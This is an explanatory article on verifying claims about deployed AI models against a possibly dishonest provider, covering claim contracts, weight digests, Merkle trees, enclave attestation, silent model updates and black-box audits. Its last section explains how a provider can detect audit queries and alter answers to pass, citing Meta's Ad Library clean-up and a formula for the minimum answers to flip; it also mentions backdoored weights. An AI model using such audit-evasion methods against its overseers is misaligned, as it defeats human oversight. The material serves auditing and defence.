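# Verifying claims about deployed AI models without trusting the developer

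## What it takes to check a claim about a deployed model

Companies that build or serve AI models publish claims about them, such as a test score, a bound on how differently the model treats two groups of people, or an assurance that a safety filter works. Customers and regulators rely on these claims, but often the company making the claim also ran the test behind it. Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true without taking the company's word for it. The company is the *provider*, and whoever checks the claim (a regulator, a customer, a researcher, an audit firm) is the *auditor*. The working assumption is that the provider may be dishonest, since a check that works only on honest providers adds little to asking them.

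Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or refuse insurance claims, which we will call cases to distinguish them from claims about the model. The insurer says the model is at least 95% accurate and that its approval rates for two groups of customers differ by at most 0.05, or five percentage points. It publishes a report that gives an accuracy of 96% and a gap of 0.03. A regulator has to decide whether to believe the report.

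### Why the published report does not settle it

The insurer chose which model to test, which cases to test it on and which result to publish before anyone outside the company saw those figures. After publication, it also chooses which model to serve. Any of these choices can make the report meaningless, even if every number in it is accurate.

Depending on the test cases, both of the insurer's statements could be true of a program that does no screening. If 95% of the cases deserve approval, a program that approves everything scores 95%, and its gap between the two groups is zero because it approves everyone in both.

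An insurer can just as easily choose which result to report. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 94%, below what the insurer promised. On a random test of 1,000 cases, it will still score 95% or better about one time in ten. If the insurer quietly runs twenty such tests, it has a nearly nine in ten chance of getting at least one score that high to publish.

Customers use the *served model*, which includes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the numerical precision, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each input), the filters, and the routing that decides which model answers. The insurer could test a large, careful model and serve a cheaper one, which is called *model substitution*. It could also update the model after the test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat", which customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek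 use to call its model, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek announced those changes in its release notes, so this was not fraud, but a score measured under that name one month may not describe the model served under it the next.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists self-reported evaluations as the available tool that developers could adopt soonest, but rates them as giving very little confidence on their own, which seems about right.

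### How many public claims can an outsider check?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) presented ideas from an April 2019 workshop, at a time when many AI companies were adopting ethics principles. The principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. The paper, whose authors came from OpenAI, Google Brain, Intel and many universities and institutes, proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely to be true. This standard is deliberately looser than formal verification, which aims for mathematical proof, because few interesting claims about AI can be established with certainty.

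Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, covering institutions, software and hardware. The institutional ones are third-party audits, red teaming, bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents. The software ones are audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware ones are secure processors, precise measurement of computing power, and computing resources for academics to check industry's results. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not be enough for responsible development without oversight bodies to shape developers' incentives.

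Six years later, in *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury devised a six-field reproducibility rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim using only the material released with it. On that rubric, 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common failures were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test protocol, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation.

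Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the evidence supports little more than that. The audit covers only 61 claims. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 21% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 13% to 33%. A different rubric would also change the result. The audit counts a claim as "verifiable" if an outsider has what is needed to check it, so a verifiable claim may still be false.

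*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, also at ICML 2026) is a larger study that graded 412 claims on a three-point scale of how well the documents supported them. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark project. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. The two studies measure different things, so the difference between their figures of 21% and 38% matters little. The more useful finding is that safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% rated as well supported and 28.1% as unsubstantiated.

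Both counts come from assessments of documents. Abraham and Bucknall instead examined whether documents can be linked to the running service, at nine companies that serve their own models. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a query is the one that was tested. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the scores. Six of the nine companies also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking outright or prohibit competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence for it. The zeros are more reliable than the overall rankings, because Abraham and Bucknall looked for a counterexample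 to each one.

### Writing the claim as a contract

Two of the three common failures Chaudhury describes, ambiguous wording and an incomplete protocol, are writing problems. A provider could fix both without new technology by stating the claim so exactly that two people with the same evidence would have to reach the same verdict. We call such a statement a *contract*, whether or not it has legal force.

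The word comes from programming. Tony Hoare's 1969 logic for reasoning about programs pairs a condition that must hold before a piece of code runs with a condition that will then hold afterwards. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, made the idea into a method for building reliable software. In the general form that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use, a contract pairs assumptions A about a component's surroundings with guarantees G about the component. In their example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that an AI agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A component M satisfies the contract if

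behaviours(M) ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where Ā is everything that falls outside the assumptions. In words: whenever the assumptions hold, the guarantee holds.

If the insurer's contract assumes household-damage cases from one state, the insurer satisfies it no matter how badly the model handles other cases. A dishonest provider will therefore want narrow assumptions that sound broad. The insurer's guarantee is about rates, so no single wrong decision can break it, whereas a single bad run breaks an ordinary program's contract. Checking the guarantee requires estimating those rates from a sample, so the contract must specify how to draw the sample.

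A usable contract needs nine fields:

| Field | Possible entry for the insurer | What the provider can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration | Digital fingerprints of the weights, precision, prompt, filters and routing rules | Test one model and serve another |
| Property | Share of decisions that match a review panel's; difference in approval rates between the two groups | Redefine "accurate" once the results are in |
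| Threshold | At least 0.95 and at most 0.05, with the 95% confidence interval on the right side of each | Count a lucky near miss as a pass |
| Population | All household-damage cases that customers file in the state | Test on easy cases |
| Sampling rule | 20,000 cases per group, which the auditor draws at random after the insurer has fixed the model | Pick the cases, or tune the model to them |
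| Measurement procedure | The test code, the treatment of missing answers, and the number of runs (one) | Rerun until the number looks good |
| Evidence | A signed result and proof that this code ran on this model | Offer a PDF |
| Log | A public entry for every test, result and change to the served model | Drop the failed test from the record |
| Expiry | Six months, or the first change to the configuration | Cite the result indefinitely |

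The configuration field matters because a model's number format can change whether it passes an audit. Zhang and Chu (2026) show this in *Same Model, Different People*, in a case close to the insurer's. They audited a language model with 24 billion parameters that classified people's employment status from 20,000 census records, and compared the rates at which it selected men and women, with a tolerance of 0.05. In FP32, a format that uses 32 bits per number, the gap was 0.0567 and the model failed. In FP8, a cheaper 8-bit format that companies use to serve models, the gap was 0.0417 and it passed. A report that named the model but not the format could therefore have given either result.

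This does not make FP8 fairer, because the FP8 version also selected more people overall, 54% against 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the FP32 version, it failed too. More generally, whenever a change of configuration reversed a pass-or-fail verdict at the original cut-offs, sampling error alone could have reversed it.

If a contract sets the threshold for the gap in approval rates at "at most 0.05" but gives no sample size or rule for borderline results, it leaves the verdict open. For two groups of n cases each, with approval rates near p, the 95% margin of error on the gap is roughly 1.96 × √(2p(1−p)/n). If the insurer approves about 70% of cases and the auditor samples 500 from each group, the margin is about 0.057, which is larger than the threshold itself. Shrinking it to 0.01 takes about 16,000 cases per group.

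The literature has no standard form for such a contract, and the nine fields combine proposals that each cover different parts of one. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes what an auditor should report about the context of an audit. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format for test results, including whether the developer or an independent party ran the test. However, it records a test after it has been run, while a contract has to set the terms beforehand. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) offers a "portable contract" for evaluating AI agents, but its current release produces unsigned files that anyone who handles them could edit.

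A law can also name a property to report on and leave the table's measurement procedure field blank. Colorado requires life insurers that use external consumer data to describe, in an annual report, their quantitative testing for unfair discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* acknowledges that the state had not yet adopted rules on what that testing should be when the December 2024 reports came due. An amended version waives the description for life, car and health insurers until those rules exist, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

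### The cryptographic tools

Five tools recur in proposals for making a contract enforceable. Each guarantees something quite narrow.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, the *digest*. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits long. Changing any bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. An auditor who has noted the digest of the insurer's weights can later check whether a file matches them bit for bit. The digest covers only the data that was hashed, so a model with identical weights can still behave differently. Zhang and Chu checked the SHA-256 digest of every array of weights before each run, and a change in arithmetic on the graphics processor still flipped about 40 of one model's 204,204 decisions. The change affected no verdict in their main tests.

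A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The insurer does not want to publish its weights, so it joins them to a long random string and publishes the digest of the result. Nobody can recover the weights from the digest, and the insurer cannot later produce different weights that match it. (The random string matters most when the secret is easy to guess. Without it, anyone could discover a yes-or-no secret by hashing both answers and comparing the digests.) Commitments are useful mainly because they fix the order of events. If the insurer commits to its model before the auditor draws the *audit set* (the test cases), the insurer cannot tailor that model to those cases. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training runs, depends on the same order: the provider posts its commitments before a random draw selects which stretches of training the checkers will examine.

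A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given document and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the document is true. An insurer can sign a false report, but it cannot later deny signing it to the auditor. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements about a model's training that include the digest of the model file, so nobody can attach them to a different file.

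An *attestation* is also a signed statement, but it is signed by a processor. It identifies the software running in an *enclave*, an area of the chip that is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) presents a prototype that runs safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 model inside enclaves and publishes the attested results to a public registry. The auditor no longer has to trust the provider about which program ran, but does have to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

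A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the insurer prove that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else about its secret inputs. The insurer could prove that the model it committed to gets 96% of the audit set right without showing the auditor the weights. The guarantee depends on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip maker. But these proofs require a lot of computation, and Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) judged in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that this overhead would have to fall before such methods could work for larger models.

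Designers often combine these methods. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sketches a system for a funding agency that uses AI to help assess applications. An applicant who doubts the outcome can check that the processor's signature is genuine, that the enclave loaded the approved model, prompt and scoring rubric, that nobody altered the output afterwards, that the evaluated file is the one the agency received, and that a trusted timestamp predates the dispute. These five checks don't establish whether the rubric is any use for judging grants.

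### Three different questions

"Is the insurer's claim true?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether the deployed model is the one the developer claims it is. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) defines verifiability as whether an outsider can establish that an AI artifact is what its producer claims it is. Digests and commitments identify the model, and attestations or proofs can connect it to the answers customers receive. Even a high test score does not help establish the model's identity.

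Another question is whether the test ran correctly. The insurer may use the right model and still drop awkward cases, correct outputs by hand or look at the answers early. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for checking research claims by AI agents, and assumes that the party making the claim may act strategically. An independent authority holds the sealed test and fixes the records before the run begins, so that a missing run, a swapped model or an early look at private scores leaves a trace. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs address the same question by tying the result to the test code.

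Cryptography offers much less help with the remaining question, whether the result holds for real users. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, asks what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Establishing that connection takes sampling and judgement. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a cryptographic certificate can rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Its argument concerns protocols that let an auditor assess a model's accuracy or fairness without seeing its internals.

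*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes the broader objection that technical verification schemes share unexamined assumptions about how to turn a messy governance problem into a computation, and that dishonest providers can exploit the resulting loopholes. Such a scheme could be worse than none, because people would trust it. The objection is strongest for the question about real users. An insurer could commit to its model, run the agreed code in an enclave and publish a signed gap of 0.03 without cheating, but use cases from a year when it had hardly any customers in one of the two groups.

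## Tying the claim to one exact model and configuration

The first field of the insurer's contract is for digital fingerprints, or digests, of the model and its configuration. *Specification binding* means tying a claim to digests of the exact model, configuration and test it refers to. An auditor who has those digests can tell whether a test result belongs to this system or to another with the same name.

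### What goes into the fingerprint

The obvious thing to hash is the weights, but the weights alone do not determine an answer. The insurer's full list would look something like this:

| Component | What to hash | Where it gets awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every weights file, including add-on files from fine-tuning | The files can run to hundreds of gigabytes |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads | The vocabulary and the template that formats each input | It sits in separate files that are easy to forget |
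| Numerical settings | Number formats, serving software and version, chip type | Defaults differ between software packages |
| System prompt and settings | The exact text, the reasoning effort, the rules for trimming long conversations | A prompt may contain today's date, so the insurer has to hash the template |
| Filters | The filter models and their cut-offs | Staff may need to change them within hours to stop a new kind of abuse |
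| Retrieval, the documents the system looks up | The document index and search settings | The digest changes whenever someone adds a document |
| Routing | The rules that choose which model and server answer | The choice may depend on how busy the servers are |
| Test | The code, cases and scoring rules | The cases have to stay secret until the test runs |

The numerical settings are probably the easiest to get wrong. Zhang and Chu point out that TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime, two common machine-learning packages, by default round numbers before multiplying them on NVIDIA chips from the Ampere generation onwards. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, loads a 32-bit model in a 16-bit format unless the operator chooses a format. A label such as "float32" therefore describes how a file stores its numbers, which may not be how the chip computes with them. Zhang and Chu want the record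 to include even the batching settings and the versions of low-level code libraries, though they admit that every record in their own study is incomplete by that standard.

The test, like the model, must be tied to an exact version. Schnabl and colleagues require digests of the underlying software image, the model and the audit code, along with build steps that others can verify. Without those steps, an auditor would know that some fixed program ran but not what it did. The design in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* also binds each input by hashing it twice, first as the file an applicant submitted and then as the cleaned text, after software has removed hidden content. The applicant can check the first digest, and an auditor can use the second to check what text the model received.

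### One added line in a system prompt

In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

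The weights did not change, so a digest of them would have been the same before, during and after those four days. The change did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API (the interface for other companies' software), yet the digest would have been the same for them too. The insurer's reported accuracy is 96% against a promised 95%, so a drop of that size would turn its pass into a fail with no change to the weights.

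The same report describes two other faults from that spring. Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Neither would change a digest of the weights, or even a digest of the weights and prompt together.

Routing can do the same. In August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A separate fault arose partly because two steps of a calculation ran at different numerical precisions and gave different results for which word was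 most probable.

These were accidents at a company that then published the details. A configuration can also change without its owner's approval. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Automatically checking the live prompt against a digest of the approved one could have caught the change, though it would not have prevented it.

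### Building a Merkle tree over the weights

A single SHA-256 hash can cover a file of any size, but checking any part of the file then requires reading all of it. A *Merkle tree* lets a computer check one piece at a time. In this toy example, the weights file is 32 KB, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

1. Cut the file into eight blocks of 4 KB, B1 to B8.
2. Hash each block: h1 = H(B1), h2 = H(B2), and so on up to h8.
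3. Join neighbouring hashes and hash each pair: h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
4. Do the same again: h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78).
5. Hash the last pair: root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678).

The root is 32 bytes long however large the file is. Suppose an auditor has the root, and the insurer hands over something it says is B3. The auditor needs only three more values from the insurer: h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes the block to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, the block is genuine and in the right place.

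Changing one bit of B3 changes h3 and every value above it, including the root. The insurer could supply false values for h4, h12 or h5678 to compensate, but to reach the right root it would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, which is impractical. Checking one block of a 140 GB model, which has about 34 million blocks, takes only 26 extra hashes, or 832 bytes.

The insurer can combine the components of its configuration in the same way. The root for the weights and the hashes of the prompt, the filters and the other components become the leaves of a small tree, whose root goes into the contract. The insurer can then show the auditor its system prompt and prove that it is the one the contract commits to, while keeping the weights secret. As with any commitment, the insurer should add a random string to easily guessed components, such as a filter's cut-off, before hashing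 them.

### A digest does not show what is running

Publishing a root proves only that the insurer knows it. The insurer could have copied the value from another company's model page without downloading the model. It could also own the right model, test it, and serve a cheaper one under the same root. If the root in the test report matches the one on the insurer's website, the regulator learns only that the insurer reported the same value in both places.

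Something therefore has to connect the digest to the computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an enclave could hash the weights and code during the evaluation, then confirm at deployment that they match. Developers could do much the same without secure hardware, but the result would be easier to fake. The paper estimated in 2025 that the enclave version was one to four years away.

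Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells AI services running inside enclaves, has published a design for this called Modelwrap. The difficulty is one of timing. An enclave's hardware signs a report on the software present at start-up, but the weights load from disk afterwards, so an ordinary report does not cover them. Modelwrap gets round this in four steps:

1. Tinfoil packs the weights into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over its 4 KB blocks.
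2. It puts the root in the kernel command line, the settings that the operating system receives as it starts.
3. The hardware includes that command line in the launch digest, its hash of the start-up software, so the signed report now fixes the root too.
4. Each time the serving software reads a block, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks the block against the root. If the check fails, the software gets a disk error instead of data.

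Altered weights therefore fail to load. Tinfoil could start the machine with a different root, but the signed report would show a different launch digest. The scheme works only if customers compare that digest with the one they expect.

Tinfoil's own benchmarks show modest overhead. The hash tree adds about 0.8% to storage, as expected from one 32-byte hash per 4,096-byte block. Packing the 554 GB Kimi K2 model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer, but this typically happens once, when the server starts, and doesn't slow the model's answers afterward.

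The checks cover reads from the disk, but once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, their safety depends on the hardware's isolation. For an open model, anyone can download the same files and recompute the root. For a secret model like the insurer's, customers can see that the root stays the same from day to day, but not which files it was computed from. The root is useful to the regulator if the accuracy test ran on a model with the same root.

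### Signed claims about models

A digest does not identify who vouches for it, so providers can add a signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed statement. An *integrity claim* is that a model has a certain digest. A *provenance claim* is that it came from a certain process with certain inputs, such as a named dataset. A *property claim* is that it has some property, such as a test score or the insurer's gap of 0.03. Each full statement ends with "as attested by identity A".

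A model usually consists of many files, and CoSAI recommends signing a single list of all their hashes, known as a manifest. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the list. NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with such a signature since March 2025. CoSAI wants developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication.

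Signing protects well against tampering and impersonation by third parties. A download site cannot alter a signed model unnoticed, and nobody can pass off their own model as NVIDIA's. Signing protects much less against false claims by the signer. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for recipients to trust the signer less in future, which does little to help a regulator who has to decide about the insurer now. The property claim would be more credible if the auditor signed it, and CoSAI's scheme allows other parties to add their own signed claims about a model.

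A model can also have a genuine signature and still be bad. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* gives the example of a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. Weights containing a backdoor still match their digest. Tinfoil points out that someone who controls the machine could swap the files after the signature check but before they are loaded, so its design checks every read.

### How providers identify their models today

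None of this helps an outsider unless providers publish identifiers that outsiders can tie a claim to. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the most detailed check so far of whether they do. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for companies that serve their own models. The questions cover version names, change logs, whether the chatbot and the API run the same model, how companies retire models, whether safety tests link to versions, and whether outsiders can reproduce outputs and monitor the service. Abraham and Bucknall fixed the scoring rules in advance and backed the scores with more than 270 pieces of evidence, including archived web pages from up to a year earlier.

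The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The order in between deserves little weight, because a single rater scored the companies and the co-author who audited the scores did not rate them independently, so there is no measure of how closely two raters would agree. First place also depends on the method of counting. Two of the points did not apply to Cohere because it has no consumer chatbot, and its 22 out of 35 is a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's 23 out of 37.

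The answers on identity are more informative than the totals:

| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version or date in the model's API name | 9 of 9 |
| Documented way to fix on one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Public list of which version each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, partially |
| Way for outsiders to link an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
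| Content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Disclosure of which dated version runs the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Anthropic only partly ties its claims to one exact model. Its system card for Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but for some dangerous capabilities it gives the highest score across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those scores are a sensible way to report a worst case, but they do not describe the model that customers use.

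Even a model card that reports thorough testing can omit the dated version. OpenAI's GPT-5 card does, though it is among the most detailed in the sample, with safety scores by category for several variants. Adding the dated name would take one line, but a customer would still have to trust OpenAI that the name in an API response matches what ran.

A score tied only to a model's name may stop applying when the developer puts a different model behind that name, as DeepSeek has done repeatedly. After the ten releases that Abraham and Bucknall traced, "deepseek-chat" pointed to an eleventh model, V4 Flash, until July 2026, when the company planned to retire the name. Including a version number in the name doesn't prevent such changes. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that "deepseek-v4-flash" referred to a preview model in April, a retrained one from July 31, and V4.1 Flash, which has a new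 architecture, from September 10. The newer name "deepseek-flash" changed models after 37 days, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6. The higher score doesn't show that the new model treats two groups of customers as evenly as the old one did.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, which are companies that serve other developers' models, on four criteria. Six met three of the criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The same model name can refer to different configurations at different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. Groq does not disclose its format, and Together AI is the only one of the seven that does.

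Replicate comes closest to specification binding. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who notes the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-identical to the tested one. That seems too generous, since Replicate supplies the hash, and a dishonest host could display one hash and run something else. Content hashes do prevent the kind of drift seen with DeepSeek, in which an honest company points an old name at a new model. Replicate's use of them also shows that exact identifiers are practical in a commercial service.

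### When a change should void the claim

The simplest rule is that any change ends the claim. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a framework for auditing software with zero-knowledge proofs, hashes the compiled computation together with the adjusted weights and lookup tables, so recompiling the program or updating one parameter invalidates every earlier proof. Under this rule, nobody has to judge which changes matter, but a provider that updates its filters weekly would need a new audit every week, and the insurer's claim would lapse whenever someone added a document to its retrieval index.

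Regulations tend to use words such as "material" or "substantial" change, which leave the decision to the provider. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- A *capability trigger* applies when scores on a set of benchmarks shift by more than a fixed amount, when the model's refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or when a new dangerous capability appears. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation.
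- A *drift trigger* applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from a recorded baseline. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies when the provider changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the tokenizer or the routing. The provider must then disclose the change within a set period.

The paper offers its numerical thresholds only as illustrations. It also acknowledges that providers could tune their systems to stay within the limits on the known tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

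The Claude Code episode suggests that threshold triggers can fail even when nobody is gaming them. Anthropic's usual evaluations showed no regression over weeks of testing, so a capability trigger based on them would not have fired. A component trigger would have fired as soon as the new instruction was added, because the prompt's digest changed. It requires no judgement about whether a change is important, and an auditor who can see reliable digests of the live system need not rely on the provider to report it. For a provider that may be dishonest, the component trigger looks like the best foundation, but requiring only disclosure when it fires is too weak.

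Zhang and Chu's rule for numerical settings could supply a stronger one. A change of chip, driver, software version or number format reopens the audit, and the old result stands only if the new configuration reproduces the decisions and verdicts on the same records. This would be cheap for the insurer. Rescoring all 40,000 cases in the contract would take about 4.6 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or roughly $16, based on their timings for a model with 24 billion parameters and the rental price they used. Those figures are for one-word classifications, and long written answers would cost more. The auditor would also have to keep the cases secret between runs, or the insurer could tune its next version to them.

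A contract can also approve several configurations in advance. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on AI coding services, defines a claim as a model together with the set 𝒢 of deployments that the contract authorises. A test for model substitution must then keep the chance of a false accusation below an agreed level α for every deployment in 𝒢, not just on average. The provider can switch between approved configurations without voiding the claim.

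A dishonest provider will want 𝒢 to be as wide as possible, or will choose a set in which the test happens to pass. Zhang and Chu call this "contract shopping", and they propose that the auditor choose the configurations before any scoring and report the full range of results. In their employment audit, that range would fall on both sides of the 0.05 limit, so the provider would have to narrow the set or accept a separate verdict for each configuration.

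### Keeping a copy for later checks

A digest is of little use to an auditor who can no longer access the model it describes. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) notes that requests to Anthropic's retired models fail on the company's own platforms, although Anthropic preserves the weights long-term. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain documentation for ten years, so a dispute could easily arise when the documentation is still available but the model is not.

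One proposal is to combine identity hashes with escrow. The provider publishes a hash as part of each deployed version's name and records the safety tests in full. It then deposits an identical copy of the system with an independent custodian, under release terms it cannot change. A frontier model might be released once openly available models exceed it on every risk the developer tracks, because publishing the weights would then add little danger. Anyone could then hash the released files, rerun the tests and compare the results with the original report.

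In the insurer's case, a regulator could hold the copy and open it only in a dispute. The Claude Code case shows why the deposit has to include the prompt, filters, retrieval index and serving software along with the weights. Replay also requires reproducible arithmetic. In Zhang and Chu's tests, strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same 204,204 decisions on three different graphics processors, but on one of them it took about 7.5 times as long as a common 16-bit format. If the original service used a faster format, an honest replay may differ slightly, so the contract should specify how large a difference still counts as a match.

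Escrow has two larger weaknesses. First, the custodian becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal the weights, which is a serious objection for the most capable models. Second, a successful replay shows that the deposited model produced its score, but customers may have been using a different model. Signed copies of past answers would help, because an auditor could run the same inputs through the deposited system and compare the answers. This check would still come after customers had relied on the claim, so escrow works mainly as a deterrent for providers that expect to still be operating when the copy is opened.

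## What an auditor can learn from queries when the provider knows it is being audited

A digest can identify the model a claim refers to, but someone must still measure that model. Most outside auditors can only send inputs and read the outputs, which researchers call *black-box* access. The insurance regulator would submit cases and record which ones the model approves. She would not see the weights, and she could not compute a digest of the software that produces the outputs.

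Regulators usually announce audits in advance, and some laws lead platforms to set up a separate interface for auditors. The provider then knows which questions come from the auditor and can answer them differently from customers' questions.

### Certifying the interface instead of the service

Suppose the insurer receives the regulator's cases through a dedicated audit interface. It runs its usual model on them and returns the results unchanged if they meet the limit on the gap in approval rates. Otherwise, it alters answers until they do. Either way, the regulator receives answers that meet the limit, and she can't tell from them whether the insurer altered any.

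Fairwashing means making a system look fair only while somebody is checking it. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that if the provider knows the queries and the fairness measure, and the auditor has no other source of information, she cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The audit then establishes "the compliance of the interface, not the platform". Sending more queries doesn't help, because the provider can adjust those answers too. The only exception is a set of queries for which every possible set of answers fails, and honest providers would fail that test too.

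The insurer doesn't even need a second model for this. It can override a few outputs by hand or with a short script.

### Meta's Ad Library

The best-documented case of a company preparing for a regulator's queries involves Meta's Ad Library, a database where anyone can search the ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching it as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams, according to internal documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed.

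Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of its ad library most often searched for to find scam ads, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. One memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement. Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared, but it is unclear how much the clean-up contributed to that, because the responsible ministry declined to comment. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

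Meta denies that any of this was misleading. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The defence has some force, since people in Japan did stop seeing those ads. But after Meta had spent weeks deleting whatever the popular searches returned, those searches no longer gave a fair sample of the ads on Facebook. The documents describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

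According to some academic accounts, Meta monitored the regulators' own searches. Reuters reported instead that staff worked from the searches of Japanese users in general. That is more worrying for auditors, because it means Meta could predict what a regulator would ask and didn't have to recognise the query when it arrived. A provider can likewise predict the queries of an auditor who disguises her accounts but takes her test cases from a well-known public dataset.

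### How few answers the insurer has to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, work out how many false answers it takes to pass. Let d be the gap in approval rates on the audit set, ε the limit, and n_min the number of audit cases in the smaller of the two groups. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate, and so the gap, by at most 1/n_min. To bring the gap down from |d| to ε, the provider must therefore flip at least

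m = ⌈(|d| − ε) × n_min⌉

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

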